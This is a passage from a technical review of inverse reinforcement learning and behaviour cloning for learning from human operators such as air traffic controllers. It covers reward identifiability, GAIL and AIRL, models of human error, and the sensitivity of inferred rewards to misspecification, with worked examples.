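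(P_op − P_a)(I − γP_op)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_op)⁻¹R lists the total future reward from each state under the operator's policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the operator's action lead on average to states at least as good as those action a leads to.

These inequalities are linear in R, so standard software can quickly find a reward that satisfies them. But R = 0 satisfies all of them, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and give two rules of thumb for choosing among the solutions. The first is to choose the reward that most clearly separates the operator's action from the next best one. The second is to favor small rewards that are zero in most states.

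In the three-plan example, if the weights must sum to 1, plan B's lead over the runner-up is largest when w₁/w₂ = 0.8. A program that chose weights to maximize this lead would then choose (3, 1) over (1, 3). That preference would come from the rule for choosing weights, since the controller has shown no preference between the two.

Optimality is also a very strict condition to impose on people, whose choices ordinarily vary. A controller may usually choose B but occasionally choose A or C in the same situation. All three choices are optimal only if both weights are zero, and that reward is useless because it is the same for every action.

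Abbeel and Ng avoid this by asking for less. They describe each state by k features φ(s), for instance whether the car has collided or which lane it is in, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s). A policy's expected reward then depends only on its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E_π [ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The expected reward of a policy π is w · μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the operator's, its expected reward is within ε of the operator's for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. So the learner can match the operator's performance without knowing what the operator wants.

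The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the operator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The designer then picks one of the resulting policies, or the program mixes them so that their average features match the operator's.

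To test this, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in a highway simulator in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The program imitated all five. The weights mostly made sense too, with collisions at −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the aggressive one. But in the style that kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, collisions received a weight of +0.01, which could be misread as a slight preference for crashing. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy's performance and explicitly excludes the weights, so this isn't a fault in the algorithm, but it limits what operators could learn by reading the weights.

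The guarantee depends on the features. Suppose one controller lets every conflict spend two minutes in the buffer, while another lets nine conflicts out of ten spend none and the tenth spend twenty. The averages are equal, so a learner can match the first controller's average while behaving like the second. If twenty minutes in the buffer is much more than ten times as bad as two, the learner does much worse than the first controller. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows only in proportion to the largest error in the assumed reward, but that error could be very large near a collision.

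Matching averages also leaves open which policy to use, since many policies can produce the same ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over whole runs that matches the averages and is otherwise as random as possible. For a run τ with total features f(τ), when actions have certain outcomes, this gives:

P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

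Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Runs with equal rewards are equally likely, and a run's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Training adjusts w to make the recorded runs as probable as possible. At the best fit, the model's average features equal those of the recorded runs.

The variation in the controller's choices now helps to determine the weights. Suppose that in 100 conflicts with the same three plans, the controller chose A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times. The weights that reproduce these frequencies are w₁ ≈ 1.01 and w₂ ≈ 1.09. With these weights, the model gives a 54% probability that the controller would choose (3, 1) over (1, 3). It also implies that the controller could do better by always choosing B, which would reduce the average cost from about 3.56 to 3.12.

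All of this extra information comes from the 30 conflicts in which the controller did not choose B. If the controller had chosen B every time, larger weights would always have fitted better, so the fit would never have converged. The gain also depends on those 30 choices being errors, with worse errors exponentially rarer. If the controller chose A on days when the next sector was busy, the weights would reflect both the controller's preferences and the missing information about that sector.

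Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. The road network had over 300,000 states, each a stretch of road, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They learned one set of weights for all the drivers, assuming that the trade-off between features did not depend on the destination. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a program that always predicted the fastest route.

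A rival model applied the exponential rule at each junction instead of to whole routes, and reached 77.3%. The two models differ when some routes begin on the same road. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the junction model gives the third route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the route model gives each route one third.

The taxi data record real human choices on a large scale, which is rare in this literature. But the improvement over a very simple guess about what drivers want was about six percentage points, and the test and training trips took place in the same city. The experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't show whether the weights would transfer.

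### Adversarial imitation and the missing reward

Feature matching requires somebody to choose the features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what happens if the reward may be any function of state and action. They worked with the occupancy measure of a policy, which records how often the policy is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting less:

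ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves that inferring an unrestricted reward in the maximum entropy framework, then finding the best policy for it, yields a policy with the same occupancy measure as the operator's. Because the reward serves only to enforce this match, someone who wants just the policy can match the occupancy measures directly, without inferring a reward.

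Exact matching would be a mistake with a finite log, because the policy would have to avoid every state and action that the log happens to lack. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, penalises differences more gently. It borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations while another tries to tell them from real examples. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) gives the objective as:

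min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_op[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D is the discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the operator. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets the weight of this term. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator trains to separate the learner's behaviour from the recordings, and the policy changes to make this harder. This avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, the step that made earlier inverse RL slow.

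The exponential lower bound for continuous actions also applies to inverse RL that learns only from recordings. Ho and Ermon's claim that compounding error is not an issue for inverse RL, because it compares whole runs instead of single decisions, is therefore too general. GAIL escapes the bound by letting the learner act and experience the consequences of its own mistakes, so for air traffic or power grids it needs a good simulator.

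GAIL produces a policy. Its discriminator acts as a reward during training, but once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it then outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A planner using that output as its reward in a redesigned sector would score every action equally. An engineer who chooses GAIL therefore gives up a reward that can be inspected and transferred, which was the motivation for inverse RL, though GAIL may still be a good way to imitate.

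### Rewards that only work where they were learned

Keeping a reward is not enough to make it transferable. Fu and colleagues start from a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and others on reward shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and change the reward to:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policy stays the same. When the rewards over a run are summed, each state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, so the terms cancel except for the starting state's Φ, which no action can change. Optimal demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish r from r′, however many there are.

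Different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, which is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a controller wants to minimise minutes in the air. At a junction, the left route takes 3 minutes and the right route 5, so the controller always sends aircraft left. One reward that explains this choice is −1 for each minute flown. Another is 0 for turning left and −2 for turning right, which is a shaped version of the first. If a military exercise then forces aircraft on the left route into a detour of 8 minutes, the first reward favours the right route, but the second still favours the left because it encodes the controller's old choice rather than the aim of minimising flying time.

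Fu and colleagues designed AIRL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, to separate the two. AIRL alternates between policy and discriminator as GAIL does, but it builds the discriminator out of a reward. Here D is the estimated probability that the step came from the operator, the reverse of the convention above:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the candidate reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the actions have deterministic outcomes, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected. In their experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL in the original environment. When they changed the environment and retrained on the learned reward, AIRL did far better. The demonstrators were programs that they had trained on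 a known reward, which they hid from the learner.

Restricting the reward to states is a limitation for operators, because some of their preferences concern actions. A controller may prefer a plan with fewer radio instructions because each one takes time and a pilot can mishear it. A designer could add a count of recent instructions to the state, but would have to think of it. AIRL can express the preference if g may depend on actions too, but Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward that is safe under every possible change of environment must depend on the state alone.

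### What would narrow the range

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe it for a general task. In the three-plan example, it contains every pair of weights with w₁/w₂ between 1/3 and 1.5, plus the pair of zeros. An algorithm that returns a single reward doesn't show how large this set is. Keeping the whole set lets an algorithm check whether every reward in it ranks the options in a new decision the same way. All the nonzero pairs rank (1, 2) above (5, 1), so the program could safely recommend (1, 2). Some rank (1, 3) above (3, 1) and others do the reverse, so the program would do better to ask the controller to choose between those two.

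Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 to infer a probability distribution over rewards by combining the demonstrations with prior knowledge. The distribution also shows uncertainty, but part of that uncertainty comes from the prior. If we assume, after the controller chooses B, that every value of w₁/w₂ within the feasible range is equally likely, the probability that w₁ exceeds w₂ is 43%. If we instead assume that every value of w₂/w₁ is equally likely, the probability is 14%. Both assumptions look neutral, and the demonstration gives no reason to prefer either.

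New kinds of choice are more informative. If the controller later faces only (0, 3) and (4, 0) and picks the second, then 4w₁ ≤ 3w₂, so w₁/w₂ is at most 0.75. This answers the earlier question, because w₁ must be smaller than w₂. Even a thousand repetitions of the first decision could not have answered it. For an engineer choosing which logs to collect, variety in the alternatives that operators faced therefore matters more here than the number of hours recorded.

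Cao, Cohen and Szpruch make this precise for operators who follow the maximum entropy model. In that model, with V(s) for the total future value of state s and λ for the amount of randomness, the reward is:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The recordings reveal the operator's policy π but not the value function V, and every choice of V gives a reward R that explains the policy perfectly, so the reward is ambiguous by one free number per state. If a second operator has the same reward but works in a different environment or discounts the future differently, subtracting one operator's equation from the other's removes R and leaves a set of linear equations for the two value functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that two distinct discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity except for a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect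 behaviour.

When a log comes from several controllers, the condition that is hard to meet is that they share a reward. If one controller dislikes delay more than another, the difference in their behaviour shows up in the equations as a difference in their circumstances. The calculation also uses the controllers' discount factors, but logs don't record how far ahead a controller was thinking.

A learner that has only recordings cannot determine even the feasible set. Ng and Russell's condition includes P_a, the consequences of actions the operator did not take. The log doesn't contain these consequences, or what the operator would do in situations that never arose. Lazzati (2024) describes the challenges of this offline form of inverse RL. A simulator can supply P_a for a power grid, but does so less well for air traffic, where the outcome of an instruction depends partly on the pilot.

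The condition is also hard to apply to large problems, because it has one inequality for each state and alternative action. With 20 aircraft that can each be in 100 places, there are 10⁴⁰ states, so there are too many inequalities to list. Describing the reward with features or a neural network makes the problem manageable, but the true reward may not be one they can represent.

### Inverse RL with human partners

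The AI4REALNET project has reasons to infer rewards despite these problems. Its three domains combine several objectives with safety requirements, and Mussi and colleagues trace many failures of reinforcement learning to a misleading reward in their position paper. They expect inverse RL to make behaviour more reliable and robust. The obstacles they list are heavy computation, the need for high-quality demonstrations, ethical requirements for data collection and the limited availability of human experts. They write that further research is needed on how co-learning based on human preferences would affect inverse RL.

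Their review describes adversarial inverse RL as a way to train a policy and cites Ho and Ermon's work as an example. The difference between GAIL and AIRL matters for the project because a GAIL policy might act like a human, and so be accepted, but would give a dispatcher no goal to inspect.

*Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) extended the method to robots working beside a person. The researchers wanted a robot arm to watch two people sort onions at a conveyor and then replace one of them. The robot and the remaining person must avoid reaching for the conveyor at the same time, which the researchers call an adverse interaction. Co-GAIL and MA-AIRL, earlier multi-agent versions of GAIL and AIRL, assume that each partner knows the complete state. In the onion task, the state includes whether the other person has judged their onion to be blemished, which the robot can't see.

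Dec-AIRL infers one reward for the team but trains a separate policy for each member, using only what that member can observe. During training, a central network with full information evaluates the joint behaviour. Afterwards, the robot runs its own policy without that network. Unlike Fu and colleagues, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues let the reward depend on actions as well as states, because they consider the conditions for a state-only reward too strong.

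The first test of Dec-AIRL used a simulated robot that feeds a patient, with a trained program providing the demonstrations. Dec-AIRL needed 35 steps on average and had 7 unwanted contacts, while MA-AIRL needed 131 steps and had 12. The demonstrator needed about 25 steps and had 4 unwanted contacts.

For the onion task, four pairs of people each sorted ten batches of ten onions. Recognition software turned the 40 camera recordings into about 25,000 steps, each with a state and an action for both people. Dec-AIRL benefited from respecting the limits of what each partner can see. Over 2,304 states, its best policy led to 27 adverse interactions, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL's best policy and 153 for Co-GAIL's.

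The physical test was much smaller. Laboratory members who had not worked on the paper sorted onions with the robot in five sessions of ten onions each.

| Team | Share of discarded onions that were blemished | Share of blemished onions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Person and robot, MA-AIRL | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Person and robot, Dec-AIRL | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The advantage over MA-AIRL is about one blemished onion per session, which is too small to establish much. The image recognition was also imperfect, so some of the robot's errors may not have come from the learned reward.

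The experiment tested the policy but did not use the reward separately. The robot did the same task in the same setting as the demonstrators, so the results can't show whether the inferred goal would apply to a different conveyor or whether a worker could understand it. The human sorters followed a fixed procedure, which kept the comparison fair but prevented them from adjusting to the robot. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues propose starting from the learned policy and continuing with online reinforcement learning for partners who behave differently from the people in the recordings, but they leave this to future work.

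## Models of human error and what happens when they are wrong

If inverse RL uses the wrong rationality model, some of the operator's errors end up in the inferred reward as things the operator wants.

### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

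Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the operator takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions b. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the operator chooses at random, and as β rises the operator chooses the best action more often.

The model is popular partly because it tolerates slips, which perfect optimality does not, and adds only one number to the problem.

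Suppose a controller often faces the same conflict and picks option A 73% of the time and option B 27% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other removes the sum:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β · [Q(A) − Q(B)])

The ratio is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1, so β times the difference in value is about 1. We can't determine either factor separately from the record. If β is 1, A is better by 1, but if β is 5, A is better by only 0.2. A careless controller with a strong preference would therefore produce the same record as a careful controller with a weak one.

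Assuming the wrong β does little harm if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that, in this case, the reward inferred from unlimited data still ranks all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the wrong β only multiplies the whole reward by a constant.

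But β may vary with the situation. Suppose the right choice is better by 1 in both quiet and heavy traffic, but the controller's β is 2 in quiet traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic. The controller then chooses correctly 88% of the time in quiet traffic and 62% in heavy traffic. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that the right choice is better by 2 in quiet traffic and by 0.5 in heavy traffic, as if the controller cared four times as much about the decision when traffic is quiet. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses a related problem in training from human feedback by adjusting β for each response that a person judges.

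The size of β also matters when there are few recordings, because it determines how much each choice counts. Suppose only two rewards are possible, one that makes A better by 1 and one that makes B better by 1. Each time the controller picks B, the odds in favour of the second reward rise by a factor of exp(β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 5. If the true β is 1, an algorithm that assumes 5 can assign almost all the probability to the wrong reward after one mistake. Consistent with this, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it in gridworlds (small simulated maps made of squares). With little data, the best results came from deliberate underestimates.

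### Errors that repeat

Suppose a second controller picks the worse of two options 90% of the time out of habit. The logarithm of 90/10 is about 2.2, so fitting the Boltzmann model gives the habitual option an estimated value about 2.2/β higher than that of the better option. More data only makes this wrong estimate more precise, since the standard error of the logarithm falls from about 0.33 with 100 recorded choices to about 0.03 with 10,000. Changing β doesn't help, because for any positive β the model predicts that the better option is chosen more often.

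Chan and colleagues classify systematic errors by starting from the standard way to calculate the value of a situation, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

A perfectly rational operator uses the true transition probabilities P, the true rewards r and a suitable discount factor γ, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Many errors amount to changing one part of this calculation.

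| Error | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The maximum becomes a random choice that favours better actions | The controller occasionally picks the second-best turn |
| False beliefs | P | The controller expects a heavy aircraft to slow down sooner than it does |
| Short horizon | γ, or the number of steps considered | The controller resolves one conflict and causes another ten minutes later |
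| Attitude to risk | r | The controller gambles to avoid a certain delay |
| Habit | Nothing, because the operator skips the calculation | The controller always turns the same aircraft first |

To account for a person's false beliefs, Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed in 2018 to learn how the person thinks the system works and to use this when inferring the reward. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), this makes the inferred reward more accurate. In that paper's own study, ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed the players understood gravity would tend to infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was.

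For short horizons, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed in 2016 how to infer a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, in which a delayed reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly. Chan and colleagues show why this matters with a gridworld in which a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond their horizon. The Boltzmann model can explain this walk only if the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the horizon vary with the situation, which seems sensible for controllers, who may plan less far ahead when they are busy.

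In 2018, Singh and colleagues adapted inverse RL to account for people's attitudes to risk. Ignoring these attitudes can reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Chan and colleagues model the perception of losses with a logarithm, so that a loss of x feels like log(1 + x) times a constant. Suppose a controller can accept a guaranteed delay of 3 minutes or take an even chance of no delay or 7 minutes. The gamble is worse on average, at 3.5 minutes, but it feels better, because half of log 8 is about 1.04 while log 4 is about 1.39. If the controller usually gambles, and an algorithm assumes that they care only about average delay, the best-fitting reward will increase with delay.

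A controller may also choose badly because they didn't notice an aircraft. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for what people attend to.

Habit is harder to model because it need not depend on the values at all. One simple way is to add a number κ for the pull of the habit, so that the logarithm of P(A)/P(B) becomes

β · [Q(A) − Q(B)] + κ

For the second controller this sum is 2.2, and we can't tell from the log how much of it is preference and how much is habit. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), among others, learn a person's suboptimality from data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that their method and those of Evans and Reddy all assume the person's policy stays fixed, so none of them covers an operator who is still learning the job.

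### Whether behaviour can separate goals from errors

The problem with κ is a small instance of a general one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The argument has these steps:

1. What a person does depends on a goal and on a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases.
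2. An observer sees only the actions. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. For any goal at all, there is a planner that turns it into exactly these actions. It can simply ignore the goal and always produce the same actions.
4. The actions alone therefore don't rule out any goal.
5. The natural response is to choose the simplest combination of goal and planner, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.
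6. Every combination that explains the actions contains enough information to reproduce them. None can therefore be much simpler than a plain description of the actions.
7. Some absurd combinations add only a few lines to this plain description, so they are among the simplest.
8. A sensible combination must also say which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. This takes additional information, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd combinations.

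Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such combinations, which they call degenerate. Applied to a controller, the first describes someone who wants nothing and just happens to give these instructions. In the second, the controller wants to give exactly these instructions, each for its own sake. In the third, the controller wants to avoid giving these instructions but always does the opposite of what they want.

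All three predict the controller's behaviour perfectly, but a machine that pursued the inferred goal would behave very differently in each case. With the first goal, it could do anything. With the second, it would copy the controller, so inverse RL would have achieved no more than behaviour cloning. With the third, it would do anything except what the controller does.

A fourth combination reverses both the sensible goal and the sensible planner, so the controller wants aircraft to collide but is extremely bad at making that happen. This explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both parts takes very little extra code.

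This differs from the ambiguity that remains when the operator is perfectly rational. Observing the operator in enough different environments can reduce that ambiguity, but here the observer already knows what the controller would do everywhere.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. The steps about simplicity depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't make the inference work. Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step, which is a conjecture, with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational. But the reversed goal is a problem even if the conjecture is false,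 because it still can't be distinguished from the sensible one by simplicity.

The conclusion is limited, and Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or planners that observation can't supply. For air traffic control, some of these are easy to make. Nobody doubts that controllers want to keep aircraft apart, and assuming this rules out the reversed goal and the controller who wants nothing. But partial assumptions work best against explanations like these, which no engineer would have believed anyway. This one doesn't settle how the controller weighs margin against delay, or whether the controller in the example prefers the usual option or is merely used to it.

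Evidence about how the operator decides could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call, and only her reasoning could distinguish them. An interviewer can ask a controller about their reasoning, but what people say they value can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

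A third option is to observe the operator on tasks with a known goal. Suppose an instructor sets a simulator exercise in which the two options score equally, and the controller with the habit still picks the usual one 95% of the time. Since the difference in value is zero, κ must equal the logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9. The sum in the work log was 2.2, so the preference part is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, which means that the controller values the usual option less than the other. This method assumes that the habit is equally strong in the simulator and at work, and that the controller adopts the instructor's goal during the exercise.

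In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn human biases in general instead of estimating a single number for one known bias. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, either on tasks with known rewards or by starting it close to noisy rationality and adapting it to the person's behaviour. The benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited. Chan and colleagues report that Shah's group attributed this to the network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation. It is unclear how well the approach would work with a better planner, but it would still need either tasks with known rewards or a person who isn't too far from rational.

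### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much accuracy the inferred reward loses when the model is nearly right. Chan and colleagues studied this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check an inference against it. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. An algorithm then calculated the probability of each of 64 possible rewards from the simulated person's behaviour.

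When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the algorithm assumed Boltzmann (noisy) rationality, the inference was often worse than keeping the initial probabilities. Modelling the right type of bias without knowing its exact strength worked much better in many cases. Even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

When the algorithm had the correct model of a person's errors, it could often infer rewards more easily from biased people than from rational ones. This was true of every type of error tested except the distorted perception of gains and losses, at least for some strength of the error and with enough data. Biased people can reveal more about their rewards because they act differently under rewards that may all lead a rational person to act the same way.

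Chan and colleagues also tested this with a simulated driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much it cared about speed. The inference was scored by log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the true reward. Guessing evenly among the four rewards scores 1.39. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, the score was 1.38, because the driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward. With a horizon of 3 steps it was 0.69, as good as narrowing four rewards down to two, because a short-sighted driver in a hurry left the road to overtake. Behaviour can therefore be informative about goals even when it isn't worth copying, but the result is encouraging only if the driver's horizon is known.

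Hong and colleagues looked for a general relation between error in the model of human behaviour and error in the inferred reward. They first proved that in tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. For any recordings and any model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

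The person in the proof is very odd. They behave like the model except in a tiny interval around each action that happens to be in the recordings, where their probabilities jump. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to be like this, and they prove a second result that excludes such jumps:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[ D_KL( π*(· | s) ‖ π̃(· | s) ) ]

θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ the inferred one. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the person's real policy π* with the model π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound says that halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

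The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this assumption. They also assume that exactly one reward fits best, which rules out the ambiguity that perfect rationality already creates.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the human model improved, whether the simulated people underestimated randomness, planned too short-sightedly or were still learning the game. For the ten *Lunar Lander* players, the researchers trained a clone on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

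This is better evidence than simulated biases alone, but the experiment was easy because the algorithm had only one unknown number to infer and the model moved straight towards the right answer. An engineer who adds a plausible bias to a model of controllers doesn't know whether it brings the model closer to how they behave.

Skalse and Abate reach much more pessimistic conclusions. In 2022 they proved that the Boltzmann model identifies the right optimal policies for any operator who takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Such an operator's behavior can therefore differ greatly from the Boltzmann formula without leading to the wrong optimal policies. The controller with the bad habit doesn't meet this condition, because they choose the worse action more often. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance for any kind of error.

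A reward that yields the best policy for the present sector may not do so after the sector is redesigned. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of the operator guarantees a reward that works in both cases, even when the model is exactly right.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error as a distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1. At 0, both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. They prove that an algorithm can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one if it assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions.

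Reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, helps explain why. Suppose an algorithm assumes γ = 0.99 while the controller's γ is 0.98, and Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere. With γ = 0.99 the added terms cancel, so the algorithm can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. With γ = 0.98 they leave a bonus of 10 for every visit to that state, which could outweigh everything the controller cares about.

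The two groups disagree largely because they ask different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward exists for which the inference goes badly wrong, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error for the true reward, under conditions that exclude many of the bad cases. They also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can mislead, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

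Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming roughly the right bias is good enough fits this explanation. Their algorithm chose among 64 rewards, none of which contained a hidden bonus of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward remains among them. So an engineer who infers two or three weights for quantities that controllers recognise has more reason for optimism than one who trains a neural network to represent any reward. But those few quantities may leave out something the controllers care about.

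None of these results shows how to detect a bad inference from the log alone. Accurate predictions of the controller's actions are not enough, because even the degenerate explanations predict them perfectly. More data does not help either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task's goal, and finds that the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations the algorithm receives.

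### Limiting the error instead of modelling it

An engineer may know roughly how much worse one operator is than another without knowing why. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses this kind of knowledge instead of a model of why operators make mistakes. It assumes that the first expert is optimal and the others are weaker, with a known limit ξ on how much less reward each weaker expert earns. A reward is feasible only if it makes the first expert optimal and keeps every other expert's loss within the limit.

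In the earlier example with three plans, the controller chose B, with 2 minutes in the safety buffer and 1 minute of delay, over A, with no minutes in the buffer and 4 minutes of delay. If the weights w₁ for the buffer and w₂ for delay sum to 1, the controller's choice among the three plans implies that w₁ is between 0.25 and 0.6. Suppose a trainee always chooses A, and an instructor knows that A costs at most 0.5 more than B. The extra cost is 3w₂ − 2w₁, or 3 − 5w₁, so w₁ must be at least 0.5. The trainee's mistake therefore narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.6, which shows that a minute in the buffer is at least as bad as a minute of delay, something the controller's choice alone could not show.

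The result depends on the limit being right. If the true w₁ is 0.4, the trainee loses 1, and a limit of 0.5 excludes the true reward. A limit of 1.75 or more would be safe here but would add no information. The weights also need a fixed scale, such as summing to 1, because otherwise an algorithm could satisfy the limit by shrinking them all. Instructors' grades of trainees don't provide the limit, because they don't measure loss in the units of the reward, which has yet to be inferred. Someone also has to decide which controller counts as optimal, and the method assumes that person's choices are free of error.

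## Learning from noisy, inconsistent and poor demonstrations

Behaviour cloning doesn't infer the operator's goal, so the operator's errors can't distort that inference as they can in inverse RL. The cloned policy reproduces some kinds of error and omits others.

### Four kinds of flaw

Suppose an operator slips in 10% of steps, at random and independently of earlier slips. The operator then completes a 50-step task without a slip in about 0.5% of runs (0.9⁵⁰). A clone that always takes the most common recorded action in each situation can avoid these slips, because the right action outnumbers them. Even with only five recorded decisions in a situation, slips form the majority less than 1% of the time.

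Early researchers on operator cloning used the term "clean-up effect" for the finding that a clone can perform better than the operator it imitates. Bratko (1997) counts this among the positive findings of work on pole balancing, piloting, crane operation and electrical discharge machining, which shapes metal with sparks.

A clone avoids the operator's occasional errors only if it always picks the action it has learned is most probable. If it instead draws actions at random from the learned probabilities, it will copy an operator's 10% error rate. The right action must also be the operator's most common one in each situation, which a good overall average doesn't guarantee. If a controller is right 98% of the time in quiet traffic but only 40% of the time in one rare type of conflict, and makes the same wrong choice in the other 60%, a clone that picks the most probable action will always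 be right in quiet traffic and always wrong in that conflict.

Differences between competent operators cause another kind of trouble. Suppose half the controllers resolve a conflict by turning an aircraft 30 degrees left and half by turning it 30 degrees right. An engineer trains a clone to output a single angle a, positive to the right, that minimises the squared error. The average error is

½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900

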